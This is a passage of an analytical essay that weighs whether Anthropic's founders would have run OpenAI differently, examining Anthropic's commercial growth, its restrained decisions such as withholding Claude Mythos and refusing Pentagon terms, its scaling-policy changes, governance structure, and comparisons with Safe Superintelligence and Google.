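OpenAI has since moved much further toward consumers, and in 2026 it began testing ads in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT. In this respect, Anthropic today is more like OpenAI in 2020 than OpenAI is. Anthropic's founders probably didn't object to the API itself, since they built their own company on one.

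Amodei told Big Technology that selling to businesses could be lucrative and would push Anthropic to build better technology. An ordinary chatbot user might not care whether a model's biochemistry improves from an undergraduate's level to a graduate student's, he said, but a drug company such as Pfizer would pay for it. His argument counts against the view that Anthropic's founders would have taken OpenAI down a slower path, because he presents pressure to make models more capable as a benefit of the business. If he had reasoned the same way at OpenAI, he might have wanted to expand the API faster than Altman did.

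Anthropic's focus on business customers is easier to reconcile with the view that its founders disliked publicity, not sales. Software for drug companies gets far fewer headlines than a chatbot for everybody, and GPT-3's researchers had wanted to avoid headlines. If so, the founders would have kept OpenAI's API and been much less keen on ChatGPT. However, OpenAI already had the consumers by the time Claude went on sale. Anthropic's leaders may have preferred business customers, or they may have gone where a latecomer had a chance. They released their own consumer chatbot within four months, and many businesses first became interested because of it.

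### Critics who see one path

In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao makes the broadest claim of similarity, writing that Anthropic diverged little from OpenAI's approach, "varying only in style but not in substance". In her account, both companies chase scale relentlessly, have grown more secretive while endorsing democratic AI development, and talk of cooperation although each began as a rival to another company.

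Hao criticizes the whole enterprise of building ever larger models, so she has less reason than most to care how two companies doing this differ. Her claim depends on what one counts as substance. She was right about scale, and the contracts of 2026 support her better than any evidence available when her book came out in 2025. But if the rules for customers, the rights of investors and the timing of releases all count as style, the different-manner view is ruled out by definition. Someone whose data a company sells, or who is hurt by a product released too early, would not call these differences style.

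Some critics within the AI safety movement argue that the founders were already speeding up AI at OpenAI, where they pushed for the jump to GPT-3 and published scaling laws that competitors could use to follow. In their view, founding Anthropic then added another company to the race. These critics also object to what Anthropic has sold since. Ten years ago, they say, safety researchers would have listed AI agents that act on the internet and write code unsupervised among the projects most worth avoiding. Such disappointment has spread, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the newly public company and the movement that helped create it.

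Most people who make this argument want AI development to slow sharply or stop, and they judge Anthropic by that standard instead of comparing it with OpenAI. Even harsh critics have conceded that Anthropic was less reckless than OpenAI in its releases, and that its products up to 2024 were not major advances on what was already available. Their argument is therefore strong evidence of how the founders would have run OpenAI's research, but weak evidence of how they would have run its business. It shows that they would have kept building larger models, which hardly anyone disputes, since they were already doing so at OpenAI.

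Anthropic's general answer is that researchers need powerful models to learn how to make them safe, and that a leading company can pull others toward better practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He also rejects the idea that he should want slower progress, and told Big Technology that he warns about the risks "so that we don't have to slow down". This may be a good defense of his motives, but it concedes the critics' factual point that he is an accelerator, since his plan is to accelerate with safeguards. If Anthropic's influence depends on being in the lead, he would also have had a reason to keep OpenAI there, and to sell whatever was necessary to pay for it.

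A weaker reply is that somebody else would have built these models anyway. Hao reports that Google's leaders would not pool the company's resources for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them, and that Chinese companies and investors also waited, so it is far from obvious that another company would have done the same in 2020. The reply was much stronger by 2023, when several companies were already competing and adding one more changed less.

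OpenAI itself makes a narrower argument, that its decisions on partnerships, releases and funding have become standard even at Anthropic. This is plainly true of partnerships and funding, and largely true of releases, since both companies keep their best models private and sell access to them. However, Anthropic has sometimes refused or delayed sales it could have made.

But the more standard these decisions are, the less they show about Anthropic's founders. If nearly every company that trains frontier models ends up with a cloud partner, an API and enormous funding rounds, then people with very different preferences are making the same choices, and those choices are almost no evidence of what they prefer. OpenAI's statement is a fair answer to Amodei's suggestion that his company is a different kind of business, but it is poor evidence of what he would have done before these decisions became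 standard.

Anthropic's founders had alternatives to selling products. Ilya Sutskever, who had set OpenAI's research direction with Amodei, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors gave it a billion dollars within months. Anthropic's founders chose to sell, and they kept doing so on a scale that survival did not obviously require. Their growth should therefore count as some evidence of how they would have run OpenAI, even if OpenAI exaggerates how much.

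### Who would have moved first

Anthropic's record after 2022 is good evidence that its founders were willing to sell frontier models to almost any kind of lawful business, take money from powerful partners and build on a very large scale. If Altman had handed them OpenAI in 2020, they probably would not have kept it a small research laboratory for long. They would have faced the same costs he did, and they have since shown that they can raise the money to cover them.

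Anthropic's growth is much weaker evidence about when its founders would have launched ChatGPT. Founders who would have launched it in November 2022 and founders who would have waited until 2024 could both have produced the revenue in the table, because Anthropic did not have to open the market in either case. For the same reason, whether its revenue is $5 billion or $50 billion makes little difference to this question.

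Computer use and Claude Code are exceptions, because each was a new kind of product that Anthropic released before OpenAI did. An agent that can act on a computer is arguably a bigger step than a chatbot. In 2022 the founders had been unwilling to demonstrate abilities well beyond what the public could already use. Two years later they released computer use without waiting for a rival to go first, although it barely worked and safety researchers had long worried about that category of product. This is better evidence for the same-path view than Anthropic's revenue, because it concerns the decision the views disagree about.

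A supporter of the slower-path view can say that the race the founders feared had begun in November 2022, and that one more product in 2024 made little difference to it. In that case they might still have held back at OpenAI, where their product would have started the race. A supporter of the same-path view can answer that if the founders stopped worrying about going first as soon as they had customers to win, they were never very worried about it. Releases in a crowded market can't settle this. A better test would come if Anthropic had a model so far ahead of its rivals that it again had to choose whether to go first, with paying customers waiting for the model.

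## Limits Anthropic has put on its own business

Anthropic faced roughly that choice in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding software security flaws and working out how to exploit them. It was the first model to beat a small test network at the UK AI Security Institute, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Many of Anthropic's customers would have paid for Mythos, but Anthropic withheld it from nearly all of them.

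If the different-manner view is right, decisions like this should set Anthropic apart from OpenAI. They are stronger evidence of the founders' motives if they were costly signals.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos to a limited group of companies and organizations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could find and fix flaws in their own programs before attackers had a comparable tool. It called the arrangement Project Glasswing and offered participants up to $100 million in free use. In October 2026 Amodei defended the company's record in a post, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei listed the delay of Mythos among the decisions that helped safety and were "very costly to us commercially".

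The restricted release probably cost Anthropic less than it seems. Anthropic has often been short of computing power, and a company that can't serve everyone loses less by turning some customers away. A general release could also have been very expensive. If criminals had used Claude to shut down a hospital, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and angry regulators, and its business customers might have left. A cautious profit-seeking company could well have started with a restricted release too, especially one with Apple and Microsoft as partners.

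OpenAI did something similar a week after Anthropic's announcement, when it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions on security work, only to vetted users. It had also released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, when Anthropic's founders still worked there. Both the founders and OpenAI have therefore held back models because people might misuse them, so this practice does little to help decide between the different-manner view and the same-path view.

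The founders' reasons seem to have changed since 2022, when they held back a chatbot partly to avoid starting a race. In 2026 they withheld a model but publicized what it could do, which showed every competitor what to aim for. This time they were guarding against misuse, and any worry about a race was secondary.

### The Pentagon's terms

Early in 2026 Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (李丹 [Li Dan], 2026), a Chinese profile of the company, reports that Anthropic wanted a written promise that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and threatened to list Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic held out and lost the contract.

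The contract was worth less than four days of Anthropic's revenue that quarter. The threat was more serious, because the label could drive away any customer that also worked for the military. The Pentagon applied the label, and Anthropic went to court. Amodei knew about the threat before he refused, so he was risking much more than $200 million.

According to Z Finance, some Anthropic investors complained that Amodei would not listen even to experienced technology executives about major threats to the company, and they cited the clash with the Pentagon as one example. Their complaint is unusually useful evidence because a decision that the company's own investors consider bad business is hard to explain as a scheme to make money, although investors can be wrong about what is profitable. Anthropic did get some benefit from the refusal. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US download chart, and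 many technology workers admired the decision. Amodei could have hoped for that kind of response, but he could not have counted on it.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown. Altman said that it prohibited mass domestic surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, so OpenAI's stated limits were close to Anthropic's. But OpenAI accepted that the military could use its models for all lawful purposes, and relied on existing law and its own technical safeguards to enforce the limits. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even if the law allowed the use, and it gave up the customer over this contract term.

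Amodei had similar disputes at OpenAI. In 2017 he objected to auctioning AGI to governments because of what they might do with it, and in 2019 he ranked his conditions for the Microsoft deal. In 2026 he objected to two uses, not to military customers in general, since Anthropic was already selling to one. Because his positions were similar across nine years, it is hard to argue that he adopted this preference to distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI.

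His October list also includes Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies based in China, which fits his reported view in 2017 that selling AGI to China or Russia was close to treason. A business motive is more plausible here, because a Chinese developer with access to Claude can train a competing model on its answers, and refusing the sale protects Anthropic's product.

### No advertising in Claude

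OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in 2026, and Anthropic decided to keep Claude free of them. Anthropic then spent about $10 million, by Li's estimate, on a Super Bowl commercial mocking OpenAI's plans.

Ads would add a much larger share to OpenAI's revenue than to Anthropic's, which helps explain why the two companies chose differently. Suppose a free user brings in $10 a year from ads. OpenAI would then earn $10 billion a year from a billion users, equal to a quarter of its run-rate revenue in August 2026. Anthropic would earn $1 billion from 100 million free users, or about 1.5 percent of its own run-rate revenue. The $10 and the 100 million are invented, but the gap would remain with any plausible figures, because businesses provide most of Anthropic's income.

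Ads could do real damage to Anthropic's business in return for that modest sum. A company that lets Claude read its contracts and code would not like Anthropic to also earn money by steering users toward advertisers' products. Leaders who cared only about profit might therefore have kept Claude free of ads, and they would certainly have publicized the decision. The promise was useful enough as marketing to justify a Super Bowl commercial, so it isn't much of a sacrifice.

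The founders may dislike advertising, but their choice not to sell ads at Anthropic can't show that they do. At OpenAI they would have had to pay for the computing used by hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing. They could have raised prices, limited free use, found more investors or sold ads. Anthropic has never had to choose among these options on anything like that scale.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

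Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to stop training a model, or to hold it back, if the required safeguards were not ready. Such a promise costs almost nothing until a model needs safeguards that aren't ready. It could then be the most expensive limit, because it might keep a company's best model off the market for an unknown time while its rivals continue.

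The third version of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the promise. In a list of Anthropic's failings that Mowshowitz discusses, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the new version abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about the risks. He also criticized a second document, the "frontier compliance framework", as a weaker alternative to the policy with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Jared Kaplan, another founder, had told *Time* in February that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors pushed ahead.

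Anthropic removed its strictest commitment just as its models were becoming capable enough to trigger it. The business motive is obvious, and it favors the same-path view. Two days after the removal, Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, so the founders were not giving up on principles in general. They still limited what a customer could do, even after removing the limit that could have stopped the company.

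OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, now allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Kaplan's reason depends on having competitors, which limits what we can infer from the change about OpenAI in 2020. GPT-3 was then well ahead of other language models, so OpenAI could have promised to stop under certain conditions without losing the market to a competitor. Kaplan's reason would have applied by 2023, once Google and others were racing to catch up, and by then the founders might have loosened OpenAI's promises as they later loosened Anthropic's.

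The remaining safeguards do have a commercial downside. Amodei's October list includes very strong biological safeguards, which he says Anthropic adopted after worrying results in trials of whether its models help people with dangerous biology. Aggressive filters are likely to block some harmless questions from legitimate researchers too. Amodei himself gave drug companies as an example of customers who would pay for better science, so Anthropic is making its product worse for a group it particularly wants. A large company might add such safeguards from fear of lawsuits alone, but its filter would probably be looser.

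### The training delay of November 2026

In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to slow down, and wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". He followed this on 30 November with a list of voluntary steps. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes three that bear on the business:

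- pauses in model launches
- a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model
- an experimental wait of 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, before Anthropic uses it for research on making later models more capable

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, from November to January, according to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

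In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The forecasters think this is a slight underestimate. The effect is probably small because Anthropic's staff can keep researching better methods during the delay, and a training run that starts later with better methods makes up much of the lost time.

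Lifland's group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. Amodei proposes a much stricter version for the whole industry, a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, with wide uncertainty.

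These estimates measure the benefit to the world, not the cost to Anthropic. If releasing its next model six weeks late cost the company 5 percent of its sales for six weeks, it would lose about $390 million at the sales rate of the third quarter of 2026. The 5 percent is a guess. The loss could be close to zero if rivals slow down too, or far larger if one of them uses the time to win over programmers.

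Anthropic may also have lost less than the announcement suggests. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one training run and would now use its chips for the later stages of training, as companies normally do between runs. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee could expose it. Both points are reasonable. Even if the delay is real, Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers, and it was paying high prices for short-term computing power that autumn.

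Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 on the morning of the announcement, after falling below their offering price of $83 the week before, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's trading can have many causes, but investors evidently didn't think Amodei had given up the company's lead. He also made the announcement 11 days after the shares began trading, when it could no longer reduce the $81.3 billion that the sale had raised.

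Pausing the launch of a finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, may cost more than delaying pretraining, because the company could otherwise sell that model immediately. But it can keep selling its older models in the meantime.

The steps seem to depart from what Anthropic had told investors a month earlier. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only with the rest of the industry. In November it slowed down alone, though only a little. Along with the change to the scaling policy, this suggests the founders are willing to pause when they choose but not to bind themselves in advance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

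If he had taken the same attitude at OpenAI, there would have been occasional delays of weeks or months, each ending with a larger and better-secured model. OpenAI would have moved more slowly than it did, but it would still have competed.

### A withdrawal Anthropic did not choose

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic did not have the option to keep selling the models, so the withdrawal doesn't show what its founders preferred, even though a list of dates on which Claude models became unavailable would include both this and the restriction of Mythos. The withdrawal was equally likely whether the founders would have run OpenAI slowly,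 quickly or under different rules, so it isn't evidence for any of these possibilities over the others.

Other cases fall between voluntary and forced. The same article reports that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Such a request is hard to refuse when the government has just forced a competitor to withdraw two models. Mowshowitz thinks that outside considerations also forced several of the decisions on Amodei's list, in ways the public can't easily see, though he doesn't think any of them was a sinister scheme. If he is right, some of what looks like voluntary restraint should be treated, at least in part, like the June withdrawal.

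### Who takes the decisions

Anthropic went public with an unusual share structure. It has five classes of common stock, and only one is for sale (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table is based on Anthropic's prospectus.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
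| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company and are supposed to balance its profits against its public mission. They appoint most of the board, which appoints the chief executive, who runs the business. If the trustees thought Anthropic was selling something dangerous, they could replace the directors they had appointed, and the new directors could replace the chief executive, but the trustees could not cancel the product themselves.

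The Trust's power in practice is less clear. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by a forum writer called loops, describes the board as it stood on 7 October, shortly before the share sale. The Trust had four of the seven seats, but one of those was vacant. If its three directors had voted against the two Amodeis and the investors' director, Dario Amodei would have decided the matter, because the chief executive could break a tie. The trust agreement is not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, calls the Trust opaque but says the trustees can stop company decisions.

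The founders' vote is mainly a defense against shareholders. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, published by The Information, cites two people familiar with the plan who said it was meant to insulate the founders from outside pressure. The founders had never had extra votes. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and the extra votes let them do so without losing control. According to Lichtenberg, their control lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run Anthropic only after enough founders have left. He sees the Trust as a body for good governance more than for AI safety.

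So far, Anthropic's governance structure seems to have affected who makes commercial decisions more than what they decide. Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms months before the founders got their extra votes, and the investors who complained could not stop him. The Trust already existed when Anthropic dropped the promise in its scaling policy. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its mission against its shareholders' returns, which allows the board to give up profit but doesn't specify when it should. OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation.

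The structure may matter more once the public owns shares. Investors who dislike a costly pause would normally try to elect different directors, but at Anthropic they can't. The founders could therefore repeat the Pentagon decision with much more money at stake, but they could just as easily ignore shareholders who wanted them to be more careful.

OpenAI's history is a reason not to rely too much on formal powers. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI used its power to dismiss Altman, but he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they tried to remove a founder whom employees preferred to the Trust, and some of those employees now have votes.

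### Restraint as a brand

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be reconciled. He points out that Amodei was very worried about AI in September, but not enough to delay the share offering. OpenAI did delay its own, and according to Li, Altman said that going public in 2026 would be unwise while work on safety and alignment was unfinished.

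Karpf's example shows a limit to the founders' restraint, though perhaps not hypocrisy. Some people told Li that a listing would serve safety because a public company must disclose more. But the listing also raised money to build larger models, so a founder who mainly wanted a slower race had a good reason to wait. Altman's explanation deserves the same suspicion as Amodei's, since OpenAI may have other reasons to avoid the stock market now that Anthropic has overtaken it in revenue.

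Amodei himself describes how restraint helps Anthropic recruit. In his November essay he writes that many recruits join because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He presents this as a way to improve the whole industry, and it may well be one. It also brings Anthropic skilled employees, who are among the scarcest things an AI company needs, and so offsets part of what the company gives up by being careful.

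Anthropic conveys a similar message in its marketing. Z Finance reports that when a board member suggested a campaign about the benefits of AI for drug discovery, Amodei immediately refused because he thought AI raised more existential questions than that. Anthropic later ran a television commercial during the World Cup that opened on gloomy images, including a row of gravestones, which an ordinary marketing department would be unlikely to choose. But telling the public that AI is frightening, and that Anthropic is the careful company, also gives it a selling point.

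Anthropic's reputation for caution makes the evidence hard to add up, because once customers and staff expect caution, the company has a commercial reason to stay cautious. If five restrained decisions were independent and each twice as likely on the different-manner view as on the same-path view, together they would multiply the odds by 32. But the later decisions might have been almost as likely on either view, in which case the combined figure could be nearer 2 or 3. This problem affects the Pentagon refusal least, because the refusal put so much of the business at risk and resembled objections Amodei had made before Anthropic had a reputation to protect.

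OpenAI has also shown restraint. After a security breach in the summer of 2026 that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Altman said OpenAI had to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt. When Amodei called for this in September, Altman publicly agreed within hours. By Amodei's account, Anthropic delayed its next model before anything had gone wrong, whereas OpenAI stopped training after the breach.

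## Competition, money and changed minds as other explanations

Anthropic kept growing fast through all its acts of restraint. Unless the founders wanted a large business all along, for reasons that would also have applied at OpenAI, that growth doesn't show that they would have expanded OpenAI just as eagerly. They may instead have expanded Anthropic because competitors left them little choice, because they needed money and influence that OpenAI already had, or because they changed their minds after leaving OpenAI.

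### The pressure to grow

In a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited a study in which experienced programmers got less done with AI tools, and asked Amodei why independent tests did not show the gains that users felt. Amodei complained of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and said that a company struggling to survive while keeping its values had no time to fool itself. He wasn't defending Anthropic's growth, so the complaint is more believable than a prepared excuse, but it is also weaker evidence of what caused that growth.

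In the same answer he said that Anthropic was trying to "keep this 10x revenue curve going". That is an ambition, and most companies survive with much slower growth. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a starker remark Amodei made earlier, that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company". But a company can grow less than tenfold a year without sitting on the sidelines.

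Later in the interview, Amodei explained how an ambition can become a matter of survival. Anthropic has to reserve data centers a year or two before it needs them. Its annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, so tenfold growth each year would take it to $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion a year of computing for the end of 2027 and its revenue came to $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold each year, it would reach only $250 billion. He therefore ordered less computing than tenfold growth would require, but enough to profit from very strong growth.

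Once a company has placed such orders, it needs revenue from customers to pay for them. Part of the pressure Amodei felt in 2026 therefore came from contracts Anthropic had chosen to sign, and founders who wanted to grow slowly could have signed smaller ones.

A slower Anthropic, though, would have had worse models and so fewer customers, which would have left it less money for the next model. A business that reaches Claude through the API can switch to a competitor's model fairly easily. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of Box, which uses Claude, told Big Technology that companies clearly value a model that is six months or a year ahead, especially for coding.

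Competition also left less time for safety decisions. In mid-February 2025, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, senior safety staff warned Amodei that people might be able to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help make biological weapons unless it had the right safeguards. Anthropic was days from releasing the model and was hurrying to keep up with other companies. A laboratory with a year's lead could have spent months studying the risk.

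Competition does not explain every launch. Amodei told Patel that Claude Code began as an internal tool. Around the beginning of 2025, he thought Anthropic's models had become good enough to speed up the company's own research, so he encouraged employees to try them. When he saw how quickly employees adopted the tool, he decided that Anthropic should probably sell it. He didn't mention any competitor. OpenAI's API had also started as an internal tool. In both cases, the founders or their former colleagues seem to have acted on an opportunity rather than in response to a threat.

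Still, OpenAI faced much less pressure in 2020 than Anthropic did after 2022. It had no API customers to lose before June 2020, and nobody else had a model like GPT-3. The two companies therefore had different options, like the leader and the challenger in the earlier example. If fear of falling behind caused most of Anthropic's growth, the founders would have had less reason to hurry at OpenAI.

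### Google and Safe Superintelligence

Other companies' behavior offers a rough test of how much competition matters. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but Google "mostly sat on it", as Big Technology puts it. In 2021 Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA but kept it from the general public. After ChatGPT came out, Google opened its chatbot Bard in March 2023, the same month that Anthropic began to sell Claude.

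Google's leaders had not founded the company to make AI safe, and they were cautious before ChatGPT partly for commercial reasons. A chatbot that invented facts could have damaged the search business that funded the rest of the company. Yet, like Anthropic, they waited until OpenAI had released ChatGPT and then released a product within months. Because companies with such different priorities behaved so similarly, their behavior in early 2023 is weak evidence of those priorities.

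Google's earlier patience is more informative about OpenAI. A company leading the field could hold back a powerful technology for years, at least if it had another source of income. OpenAI was leading the field in 2020, so competition could not force it to sell GPT-3. But it had no search business to fund its work, so a shortage of money might eventually force it to sell.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, made a different choice from both Google and Anthropic. In its founding statement, SSI promised "one goal and one product" and described a business model that would keep its research "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". But it still planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

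More than two years later, it has kept to that plan. It had released no model, product or research paper by 25 November 2026, according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch. An investor had said the company would launch a model in August, but it did not. FutureSearch gives it a 3 percent chance of releasing or announcing anything by the end of the year.

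SSI has not lacked offers or money. Meta reportedly tried to buy it in 2025. SSI refused, although Gross then left for Meta. The company has about 50 employees and has raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that the Nvidia deal also gives SSI about ten times its previous computing power.

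Even so, SSI is not entirely free of commercial pressure. Nvidia probably expects to earn back its investment by selling SSI chips, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), and some investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that he still saw merit in staying out of the market and its "rat race", which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But when Patel asked whether SSI would still go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He had come to think that people need to see powerful AI in use to understand it.

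So a group of well-known researchers could refuse to sell anything and still have a company. Amodei's fear that Anthropic would stop existing therefore looks exaggerated, though SSI never had customers to lose. His fear that Anthropic would lose to competitors looks more reasonable, because SSI has not shown that it can match the best models, and FutureSearch doesn't expect it to have a model in that class until about June 2030. SSI has raised less in total than the $12.65 billion that Anthropic spent on operations in 2025.

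SSI raised its first $1 billion in September 2024, when ChatGPT had already made investors eager to back famous AI researchers. Anthropic had planned in early 2023 to spend the same amount over 18 months. Investors might have given Anthropic that money without asking for a product, but nobody had yet shown that they would.

Pressure is therefore a partial excuse. In the earlier numerical example, Anthropic's growth barely favored the same-path view if founders who would have slowed OpenAI had a 0.85 probability of growing fast as challengers. SSI is a reason to lower that figure, since it was a comparable team and declined to compete for customers. At 0.7, the growth would raise the probability of the same-path view from 50 to 56 percent. But SSI is only one company, and its founders may have been in a better position to refuse.

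### Paying for the next model

The second explanation starts from the rising cost of training leading models. In late 2024 Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that most leading companies were training models for roughly $1 billion, give or take a factor of three. He expected that to rise to a few billion in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026, with plans for $100 billion computing clusters by 2027. GPT-3 had cost tens of millions. All the money SSI has ever raised would not pay for one model at the price he predicted for 2026.

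Amodei's early pitch to investors was that Anthropic had the talent to build cutting-edge models at a tenth of the usual cost. If that was true, it would have helped for a while. But when the usual cost rises tenfold in two years, a company with that advantage ends up paying what such a model usually cost two years earlier.

Sutskever disputes that a laboratory needs so much. He told Patel that SSI's funding, then $3 billion, went further than it seemed because other companies spend heavily on serving customers, sales staff and research into product features. Patel objected that by public estimates OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that companies like OpenAI divide their computing power among many projects, and that SSI needed only enough to prove its ideas.

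The two men's business plans follow from their views about research. Sutskever thinks the field is short of ideas, so he can do without revenue for now. Big Technology calls Amodei perhaps the purest believer in the scaling laws among AI research leaders. Someone who expects bigger models to keep getting better would also expect a laboratory without a large income to fall behind, however good its ideas are.

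Amodei already believed this at OpenAI, where he insisted on the largest possible jump to GPT-3. The cost of training would therefore have given the founders the same reason to sell products if they had run OpenAI. Unlike competition, this explanation supports the argument from Anthropic's growth.

For a time, the founders may have hoped to get the money from people who shared their worries. Sam Bankman-Fried was one of several early investors from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them fear advanced AI. FTX paid a reported $500 million for 13.56 percent of Anthropic, which implies a valuation of about $3.7 billion. The investment was about four times what Anthropic had raised in 2021.

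Anthropic had already received FTX's investment when the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, but it could expect no more money from FTX. The exchange's administrators later sold its stake in Anthropic to repay creditors. Most of the billions Anthropic raised after the bankruptcy came from cloud companies and investment funds, which expect a return. A laboratory that depends on such investors needs a product sooner than one funded by a rich sympathizer.

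It is very hard to say how much FTX's fall contributed to Anthropic's commercial turn, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks later, and either event could have persuaded the founders to start selling. In their own explanations, the founders clearly cite only ChatGPT's release, but Anthropic has little to gain from reminding people that it once relied on FTX.

### Does a leader need to race to the top?

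Amodei also wants Anthropic to succeed so that it can drive a "race to the top", in which its example pushes other companies to do the right thing. He told Fridman that once they copy a responsible practice, Anthropic loses its advantage and has to find another.

His main example was interpretability, Chris Olah's field. Anthropic funded this research for three or four years without any commercial use for it. Other companies later started interpretability teams, some because the work inspired them and others because they did not want to look irresponsible.

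If the theory is right, a founder who cares only about safety could still want a very successful company, because competitors are unlikely to copy a failure. Anthropic's growth would then not show that its founders love commerce. The theory is also convenient, because it can justify almost any amount of growth, and Anthropic can use it to reassure employees and customers who might otherwise be uneasy about the company's size.

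In the interpretability example, a fairly small laboratory with admired researchers seems to have been enough to influence competitors. Other companies had already started copying the research by late 2024, when Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $1 billion, and recruits came for the work itself. A run-rate of $80 billion may give Amodei more influence over governments and competitors, but his best example of the race to the top dates from before Anthropic had that revenue.

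There is also some doubt about whether Anthropic caused the changes it takes credit for. Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that competing laboratories that adopted similar safety frameworks after Anthropic could have done so because they all faced the same pressure from regulators.

Even if the theory is correct, someone who already runs the leading company has much less of this motive. In 2020 other laboratories were watching OpenAI closely. If its commercial decisions became the industry's standard, as its spokesperson claimed, OpenAI had the kind of influence that Anthropic has spent billions trying to acquire. Founders in charge of OpenAI could have set an example by changing its practices, without first having to win customers.

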